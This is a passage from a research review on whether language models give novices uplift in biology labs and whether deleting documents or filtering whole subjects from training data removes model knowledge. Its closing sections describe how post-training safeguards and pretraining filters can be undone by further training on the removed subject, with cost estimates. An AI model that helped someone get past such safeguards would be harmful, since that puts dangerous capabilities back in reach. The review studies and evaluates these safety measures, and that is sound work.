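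To get a more precise estimate, they combined all five tasks in an analysis that allows for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They chose this analysis after seeing the results. The analysis suggests that using a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20 in 100 novice bakers succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with a model, but anything from 15 to 52 is plausible.

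Most of the evidence of a benefit comes from two other results. For the first, the researchers measured partial progress by breaking four of the tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling the DNA. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

The second is cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive over several generations. The model group succeeded 68.8% of the time and the internet group 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 63%, and that difference was statistically significant. However, this was one of several comparisons,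 and it leaves out everyone who dropped out.

Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated how many novices would succeed in both groups, as well as how much the models would help. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results.

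Cell culture, though, was easier than expected. More than half the novices managed it with only the internet, even though it depends on sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. This supports those in the dispute over tacit knowledge who think beginners can teach themselves basic skills.

### Standard instructions and particular materials

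The internet group could read research papers, textbooks, protocols and old forum discussions, so a model that only recited one of these sources would mainly have saved its user a search. This may partly explain why the model group started more tasks and submitted its first requests for materials sooner.

The participants' conversations with the models partly fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues found that participants got step-by-step instructions for cell culture. The technique is routine and many documents describe it, so a model could produce usable instructions by recalling one text, combining many, or drawing on general familiarity with such procedures. Researchers would need to compare the transcripts with the published texts to tell these possibilities apart.

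The DNA task instead required participants to work out which of the available pieces would fit together and which materials to use. The models often gave wrong answers. The model group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones about as often.

Similarly, a baker can find out how long to knead dough from any of thousands of cookbooks, but no document covers which of the unlabelled flours on a particular shelf will make a certain loaf. The baker has to examine the flours and reason from general knowledge, and verbatim recall is of little use for that.

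Participants also needed help that text can't easily provide. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration shows sterile technique or what healthy cells look like better than a written conversation does. If so, better recall of written procedures would not have helped them much.

The novices may not have used the models well, either. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Between the second week and the eighth, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Heavier use did not clearly predict success at cell culture, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. As METR points out, a trial like this measures the model's ability and the user's skill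 together, so it may underestimate what a practised user could achieve.

Unlike a real attacker, participants didn't have to buy equipment, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Why the DNA task failed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the transcripts to find out whether poor advice or poor bench skills had limited the model group's performance. The original figures seemed to show that bench skills were the problem. Active Site had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested any materials for the DNA task requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task.

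Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options at once, with the right ones somewhere among them. The participants' notebooks revealed what each person had actually used in the final attempt:

| Stage | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a workable combination | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
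| Succeeded | 12 |

About half of those who requested materials therefore could not have succeeded, however good their technique. Of the 29 who could have, 12 did (41%), compared with the 21% implied by the original figures.

The 41% success rate may be too high for everyone else, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. As an upper estimate, if all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the model group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who finished. Better advice could have turned the model group's slight disadvantage into a substantial advantage, though most of the group would still not have finished the product.

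Choosing the materials only required analysis at a computer, so a lack of tacit manual skill can't explain the errors there. But even with the right materials and method, 17 of the 29 failed, so a lack of practical skill may have been a second obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models were much less reliable when a question was badly phrased, as novices' questions often are. The researchers expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Correct advice doesn't guarantee a correct result, so testing this prediction requires novices to use the newer models at the bench.

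Better recitation probably explains little of the improvement, because the 2025 models' errors were about the trial's own materials rather than a published procedure. One alternative explanation is that the newer models were trained on descriptions of the trial, which appeared in February 2026. Testing the models on new materials would rule that out.

### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

An earlier experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows in more detail how novices use a model, though it was far too small to measure uplift. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The task took three days,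 and anyone who failed could try once more.

| Result | Model and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If the model made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to the model about one time in four. The gap also shrank after the second attempt. Experts briefly helped participants who were stuck, so the figures don't show how either group would have done without that help.

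The researchers' observations are more informative about recall. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The instruction may well be right for some other machine, but a user needs instructions for the one on the bench. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, but participants then complained that its answers were so long and detailed that sorting through them slowed the work, so a more complete text was not always more useful to these novices.

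### Larger gains at a computer

The strongest evidence that models help novices comes from tasks with no physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and each worked under only one of these conditions.

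The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is a large improvement, but novices with models were still wrong most of the time.

| Test | With models | Internet only |
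|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 10% |
| DNA design task from ABC-Bench | 78% | 17% |
| Long virology task, with the source paper supplied | 53% | 58% |

On three of the four tests with an expert comparison group, novices with models outscored experts who had no AI. These results differ from the Active Site trial partly because the model's answer can be the finished product in a computer-based task, while in a laboratory somebody still has to carry it out. Hall describes a similar gap among professionals in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

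The study also tested models working alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. On most tests, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with models, so the novices were not simply copying its answers. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. More than 80% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Some may have rejected correct answers because they couldn't judge them well. Even when participants with models reported complete certainty, they were right only about 45% of the time.

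On one test, Humanity's Last Exam, the novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The difference might show the value of a person and a model working through a problem together, but some of the questions had appeared online in full. A few participants found them, so the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

### Error correction or access to the text?

Zhang and colleagues tried to identify which kind of help mattered most. They used language models to classify the participants' written responses, without information about which participants had AI access. Access to a model increased the share of responses showing a major error correction by 37 percentage points. It made no clear difference to how often participants did their own research or wrote their own explanations. The researchers suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the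 improvement than explaining or gathering information.

But when asked which help was most useful, only 12% of participants chose spotting errors, while 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. People may be poor judges of what improves their answers, but the analysis has weaknesses too. The confidence interval for error correction is wide, running from about 6 to 67 percentage points. The classification also relied on what participants wrote, so it could have missed explanations they used without repeating. And the study did not give some people only error correction and others only explanations, so it can't show that either one caused the higher scores.

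The long virology task comes closest of any in these studies to testing the value of the text itself, because both groups received the published paper on which the task was based. The models gave no advantage on this task, and the internet-only group scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper changed the task from finding the right source to reading it.

This is some evidence that access to the right text matters. Novices needed less help when they had the key document, so on the other tests the models may have helped partly by supplying information that the internet-only group failed to find. The models could have recalled that information, but some of them could also have found it by searching the web. An accurate summary would have been enough, because nobody needed the paper's exact words.

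However, this result isn't enough to conclude that a model adds nothing once a person has the document. It comes from one task, in which the models did not receive the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions to participants, and some models refused to help.

A second set of results suggests that models, too, can have knowledge and fail to apply it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found that agents rarely chose the right next experiment from a laboratory's real records, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice who doesn't know which hint to give would probably not benefit from that knowledge.

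### Trials with experts

Experts can make better use of a model's answers than novices can, even though novices have more to learn. They can ask precise questions, recognise wrong answers and fit good suggestions into work they already understand. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason models have helped trained researchers in other projects more than they helped novices in the laboratory trial.

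Developers have tested experts mainly on written work. In one series of trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 report on its testing of that model, describes two later trials, one on a virology protocol and the other on a catastrophic biological scenario.

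*Section 2*, a set of online notes on that card, gives the main figures for the protocol trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 made by those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But if one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, a protocol with four is still some way from usable.

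Trained biologists already know how to find published protocols, so a model that only recited them should have helped this group relatively little. Their gains more plausibly came from the model's help in choosing between methods, filling gaps and removing mistakes. But a model can also save an expert hours of reading, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

Later models have not changed Anthropic's view that Claude can help with known weapons but can't replace the experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states this view with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the newer model shares several of the weaknesses behind it. According to MCNAIR, the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on failures to show strategic judgement, produce original ideas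 and give well-calibrated technical guidance, none of which is a failure to remember a document.

The judgement about known weapons is harder to interpret. Making something known draws on more published material, so recall could matter more, but it also involves the routine instructions and troubleshooting that models help with most. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) states that protocols written by models have proved feasible in a laboratory and that models are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting support. These results concern the quality of the advice, and the Active Site trial shows that good answers to well-posed questions don't necessarily lead to success in the laboratory.

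### How a trial could isolate recall

A trial could measure the value of the text directly by giving it to some participants. For example, researchers might divide novice bakers with internet access into four groups. One group would get nothing else, one a complete recipe, one a model, and one both.

Suppose 20 in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 40 in 100 with a model. If 38 succeed with the recipe, supplying the text could account for almost all of the model's benefit. If only 22 do, the model must be helping in some other way. The fourth group would show whether the model still helps bakers who already have the text.

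Even this design would not show whether the exact wording mattered, because a model could paraphrase the recipe. Researchers would have to compare the participants' conversations with published documents to find passages the model recalled verbatim, then check whether people who received those passages did better than people who received paraphrases. Active Site recorded its participants' conversations, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

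The trial would also need to be large. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% with 90% probability takes a little over 100 people per group, and smaller differences take many more. The Active Site trial, with about 76 people per group, cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and four new leading models came out while it ran. Its author thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost, and proposes a new round every six months.

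## Does deleting a particular document change what a model can say?

Deleting a document often does little to stop a model from reproducing wording that also appears in other documents. In the most direct experiment, researchers trained a new model without passages that an earlier model could complete, and the new model still completed about 40% of them. Deletion probably matters more for a fact that few documents contain, though the evidence for that is less direct.

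### Deleting passages and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, worked in four steps:

1. They trained a language model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document and gave the model the first 25. If its most probable continuation matched the other 25 exactly, they put the passage on a list.
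3. They deleted every listed passage wherever it occurred in the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and repeated the test.

The main results come from a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which completed 151,598 passages in the second step. The researchers then ran the last two steps with increasingly broad rules for what to delete. The broadest rule removed any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with any passage on the list.

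| What they deleted | Share of training data deleted | Listed passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a listed passage | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Stretches sharing 20 consecutive tokens with one | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Stretches sharing 10 consecutive tokens with one | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Stretches sharing 5 consecutive tokens with one | 31% | 1.1% |

Models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The smallest model, with 304 million, still completed 48% after exact deletion.

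The first model completed the surviving passages perfectly, but their counterfactual memorization scores would be near zero. As *TRAP* (2026) explains, the score cancels out whatever a model learns about a text from the rest of the data.

Deletion may not account for all of the other 60%. Training varies from run to run, and the researchers selected passages that the first model happened to complete. A second model trained on the unchanged data would probably have missed some of them too.

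Deleting one document is also a weaker measure than deleting a passage everywhere. If a bread recipe appears on ten websites, removing one page leaves nine exact copies, whereas even the narrowest rule in this experiment would remove all ten. However, the researchers tested only the openings of documents, where titles, menus and standard notices are common. After deletion, a model might reproduce the main text of a recipe less often than it reproduced these openings.

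### Why some passages survived

To find out where the surviving completions came from, Liu and colleagues picked a few at random and searched the original training data for text within 20 edits of each. They found near-copies every time. One surviving passage was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Exact deletion had removed one version of it but missed others that contained an ellipsis or were capitalized differently.

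Models could still produce other passages after deletion because shorter pieces of them appeared throughout the training data. One website used the same advertisement on every page and changed only the title of the essay it offered to write. A model that has seen the advertisement with other titles can complete it with a new one, just as Pythia completed templates.

Deleting shorter overlaps removed most of these cases. The passages a model could still complete under the broadest deletion rule were mainly patterns it could continue without having seen a particular source, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and a list of consecutive dates. The researchers checked this partly by testing a model trained on entirely different web pages. This model could also complete more of the remaining passages as the deletion rule became broader. The researchers found no case of a model creatively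 composing a deleted passage. Every remaining passage they examined either resembled neighbouring text or continued a recognisable pattern.

Formulaic text is hard to remove by matching strings. A 50-token passage contains 46 runs of five tokens, so the list of 151,598 passages yields up to seven million short phrases. Many of them are ordinary English, which is why the broadest rule deleted almost a third of the data. A developer removing a single bread recipe would have only a few dozen phrases per passage to match, but one might be "let the dough rise until", and deleting every stretch of text that contains it would damage thousands of other recipes.

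Deleting a document can remove its specific details even when near-copies preserve most of its wording. Suppose the deleted recipe calls for 430 g of flour and the remaining near-copies call for 500 g. The new model may reproduce the sentence but write 500. An exact-match test would count this as successful deletion, which is correct for the quantity but not for the wording, nearly all of which survived.

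Developers also can't rule out recitation of a text by searching the training data for exact matches. In a second set of experiments, the researchers constructed training data that shared no long run of tokens with a chosen harmless text, such as a newspaper article. Models trained further on this data could still complete the text, and larger models generally did so more successfully. This doesn't show that models can recite a text from nothing, because the constructed data clearly contained information about it.

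Retraining a model without a text is also the standard for unlearning methods, which are meant to achieve the same result with less compute. Liu and colleagues point out that even if a method achieved this perfectly, the model would still be able to produce some of the text.

### Near-copies that deduplication misses

Developers already delete a great deal of repeated text for other reasons. Deduplication, which keeps only one copy of a repeated text, reduces recitation and the compute needed for training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web pages. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on two deduplicated versions, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. About 1.9%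 of the tokens from the model trained on the original collection belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, compared with between 0.1% and 0.2% for the other two models.

Those results concern the removal of many copies at once. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that a model generates a passage with ten copies in the data about a thousand times as often as a passage with one. If the frequency is proportional to the cube of the number of copies, which would fit those two points, deleting one of ten copies reduces it by only 27%. Deleting nine reduces it by about 99.9%.

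*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that deduplication reduced recall of passages with up to about 100 copies but didn't help for those with more. This is probably because any large-scale method misses some near-copies, and a text with hundreds of exact copies usually has many near-copies too. Lee and colleagues had noticed that near-copies on the web often differed only in names, places, products and dates, so a search for exact matches easily misses them.

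In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much these near-copies contribute. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens, inserted half of them into a collection of public-domain books and trained existing models further on the books. Each inserted passage appeared once unaltered and nine times in altered versions. The researchers then tested how well a model's token probabilities distinguished the inserted passages from those left out, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

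| Altered version | Effect compared with one exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Suppose a bread recipe has nine near-copies, each worth 0.6 of an exact copy. Together with the original, they are equivalent to 6.4 exact copies. Deleting the original leaves 5.4, or 84% of the total.

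Most of this effect comes from shared wording rather than shared meaning. A passage garbled by replacing 15 tokens with random ones still had 0.43 times the effect of an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. Paraphrases that kept more of the original phrases had more effect. Ntumba (2026) writes in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, an Imperial College news article about the study, that reworded text counts nearly as much as exact copies. The figures support this for lightly edited text but not for full paraphrases.

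The experiment measures traces of a whole passage in a model's probabilities, so it can't show whether the model recalls a particular number from that passage. Near-copies of a recipe that each give a different amount of flour would strengthen the model's memory of the wording without teaching it the right amount. The models were also small, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and the researchers suggest that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

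Some texts have many near-copies. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100-token passages with about 1,000 exact copies each. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting every version that shared 50 consecutive tokens with the passage would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits.

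The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated passages and don't expect a random passage to have many near-copies. A procedure published once in a specialist journal may have none, while a standard technique that the same research group describes in many papers is more like the passages in the study.

### Do facts and methods depend on particular documents?

A paraphrase does little to help a model recite the original wording, but it can teach the model the same facts. To judge how deleting a document affects a model's abilities, researchers need to know which documents its answers depend on. Removing each document in turn and retraining the model would show this, but it is impractical for millions of documents.

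Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They ask how the model's parameters would shift if one document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of a given answer. The estimate is

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here L is the model's loss on the document, f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇ (the gradient) is how each quantity changes with the parameters. H is the curvature of the overall training loss, which roughly describes how strongly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable and the rest of the data does little to limit that movement. A score of 1 means the answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable.

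Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions that required simple mathematics. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer, then searched the 500 most influential for the answer itself.

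| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The data did contain some answers to the reasoning questions, but the documents containing them had less influence. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

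The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve that type of problem. A document giving the method for finding the slope of a line, in code or mathematics, was among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. Most factual questions did not share influential documents in this way, and individual documents usually had more influence on their answers.

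Ruis and colleagues call what the models learn from these documents "procedural knowledge", by which they mean general methods of solving problems, such as the formula for a slope, rather than laboratory protocols. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term similarly, for knowing how to break a problem down, choose an approach and check the result. In a bread recipe, the amount of flour is a fact, while knowing how to scale the ingredients to a larger tin is procedural knowledge in this sense.

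Wu and colleagues provide some separate evidence that methods carry over between problems. They gave models short descriptions of methods taken from solutions to other problems, and accuracy rose by 8.9% on average compared with models that used the same amount of computation without the descriptions. Ordinary documents often helped little. The models were given the methods while they were working, so the experiment doesn't show what they had learned in training.

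### How far to trust the influence estimates

The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training data, so the models might depend on rare documents for reasoning too, and the sample might have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and influenced the answers to many similar questions. However, in the larger model, the few most influential documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. This fits their account less well, though it may be noise.

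The calculation is also approximate because it ignores how training changes the model's attention component and leaves out the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions. Separately, the researchers removed the documents scored as most influential from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, which suggests that the scores identify documents that affect accuracy. They did not repeat this test on the original training data, and they describe their results as evidence rather than proof.

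The study covered only simple mathematics, so it is uncertain whether the same division holds for troubleshooting an experiment or adapting a protocol. Its estimates also apply only to small changes in one document's weight. If ten documents contain the same fact, each may have a modest influence, but removing all ten could erase the fact from the model. Some of the influential documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the English wording would not have found them all.

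### When one document matters

The effect of deleting a document depends on how many other documents can teach the same thing. Suppose a model without any source for a certain recipe guesses the amount of flour correctly 10% of the time. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| Documents giving the amount | Correct with all of them | Correct after deleting one | Correct after deleting all |
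|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 10% |

Deleting a single document can remove a fact completely only if no other training document contains that fact. But a model is less likely to have learned a fact that appears only once in its training data, though larger models need fewer repetitions. To remove a fact with several sources, a developer has to find all of them, including paraphrases and translations.

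Even a successful deletion may not matter to someone following the procedure. Suppose a model can no longer reproduce a deleted recipe's quantities of 300 g of water and 430 g of flour. It may still have learned from many other recipes that water usually weighs about 65% as much as the flour. It could then suggest 280 g of water, which also makes a good loaf. The deletion would matter if the bread worked only with an unusually wet dough, because 280 g would then be too little.

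Thousands of recipes follow the 65% rule, many without stating it, so keeping a model from learning it would require deleting much of what has been written about bread.

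## Does filtering a whole subject out of the training data remove the ability?

A developer can try to remove everything written on a subject, rather than just particular documents, and train a model on the rest. Models trained this way know much less about the subject and lose very little else. However, they can still use the information if someone supplies it, and anyone with a model's parameters and suitable documents can teach it the subject.

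### How much knowledge filtering removes

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most detailed experiment on this question, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests, which is proxy knowledge for biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A simple program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total.
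2. A small language model examines the other documents and estimates whether each one really concerns the subject. The filter removes those that score above a threshold.

If the subject were sourdough, the list might include "levain" and "autolyse", and the second stage should spare a novel set in a bakery.

To build the list, the researchers had a language model pick out specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject. The list caught 98% of the test documents on the subject, but about half of the documents it flagged were about something else. Running both stages added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

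The strictest version of the filter skips the second stage and removes every document the list flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training, or about 35 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the original data and on several filtered versions, using 550 billion tokens for each model. Random guessing would score 25% on both kinds of question in this table, and the last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

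| What the filter removed | Fill-in questions | Robust multiple-choice questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 43.0% | 56.0% |
| Everything the list flagged | 24.4% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Everything flagged in the main phase, both stages in the final phase | 26.8% | 34.0% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 25.7% | 35.3% | 57.4% |

Every filtered model scored close to chance on the fill-in questions. On the multiple-choice questions, the strictest filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may reflect real knowledge from ordinary biology, and some may reflect test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect such tricks in another experiment where the two formats gave different results.

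The strictest filter lowered the model's score on the general tests by half a percentage point, while models trained with the two gentler filters scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model. For one of the gentler filters, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the list had flagged but the second stage had cleared, so the training data still contained a similar amount of science.

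Even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, though. It scored only 11 points above chance on the fill-in questions, because the researchers trained it just long enough to pass 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size but trained on far more text, scores 46% on the same fill-in questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same filtering would leave a much stronger model with as little knowledge.

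Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents that a classifier judged to contain harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The post describes this as a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had scored above the 25% expected from chance. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, the share it knew fell from about 12% to 8%. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss.

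One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues targeted harmful content, while the word list in *Deep Ignorance* also matched a good deal of ordinary biology. The studies used different models and questions, though, so comparing them can't establish that breadth was the cause. Chen and colleagues could make their filter stricter by lowering its threshold, but they found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

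### Single tokens and larger models

When only one paragraph of a document concerns the subject, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the unrelated text or keep that paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their method would remove a focaccia recipe from a travel article and leave the description of Genoa.

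Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they tried instead to remove medicine while preserving biology. They tested two ways of filtering tokens. One leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering by how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text as well as the filtered one. Matching the largest model trained with placeholders would take less than 1/7,000 of the computing power that model's own training used, while matching the largest model trained with document filtering would take about 1/30.

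Both kinds of filtering left the largest models near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The difference was clearer when the models answered common health questions in their own words. An AI judge rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but not in other fields.

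Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, even though a larger model might be expected to be better at working out missing facts from related subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model gets better at predicting specialist text mainly by learning ordinary language, which it can learn from any document, while a larger model has more to gain from the specialist documents themselves. For example, a small model learns that recipes contain sentences like "add the flour", while a larger one starts to learn how much flour to add, which it can learn only from recipes.

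The gap is always measured against an unfiltered model of the same size, so it can widen with scale even if larger filtered models perform no worse on the filtered subject than smaller ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October 2026 study by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, illustrates this distinction with models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from words. Scientists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

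They compared the models' predictions of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071, about a third as much, with it. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 either way. At the largest size, filtering lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.124.

If text models behave similarly, a developer can't assume that a filter that keeps today's model below some danger level will do the same for a model a hundred times larger. The largest model size reported in these studies is 6.9 billion parameters, the only size *Deep Ignorance* tested, so there is no published trend for models as large as the leading commercial ones.

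### Mislabelled documents and removable modules

Filtering depends on accurate labels, and a labeling method that does well in a test can work poorly on real training data. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of identifying harmful documents. Giving a large model written instructions worked best on artificial test documents. But when they added this method as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

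Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled text that gets past the filter could give them a dangerous ability. Their alternative, developed at Anthropic, leaves the subject in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into a set of parameters that the developer can remove.

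Roland and colleagues, mostly at the company AE Studio, extended this idea with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. In their main experiment, virology text always adjusted the virology modules but adjusted the shared parameters only half the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collected in the modules. The developer can then switch the modules off for the public and leave them on for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language), one training run yields 16 combinations of subjects switched on or off, whereas filtering would require training a separate model for each.

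Each model's score is the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needed to become equally good at predicting text on the subject. A score of 1 means that removal had no effect. When every document had a label, GRAM removed about as much of the ability as filtering did. When half the labels were missing, the score was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM.

Filtering does badly when documents on the subject are unlabelled, because it leaves them in the training data and the model learns the subject from them. GRAM lets unlabelled text adjust every part of the model. The researchers think that once a module has begun to specialize in virology, further unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module.

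Much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is general skill in predicting English, so a score of 0.60 doesn't show that the model kept much virology. The score also isn't comparable with Rathi and Radford's figure of one seven-thousandth, which comes from comparing separately trained models of many sizes rather than stages of a single training run, and neither number measures what the model could tell a user.

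### Teaching the subject again

Filtering seems to last longer than safeguards added after training, which a few hundred steps of further training on the subject can often undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on papers about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted relearning it. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model for its own use, didn't bring the knowledge back either.

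But this is a small amount of training in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that a run of that length costs about $50 in computing time, and they estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable documents and the skill to use them.

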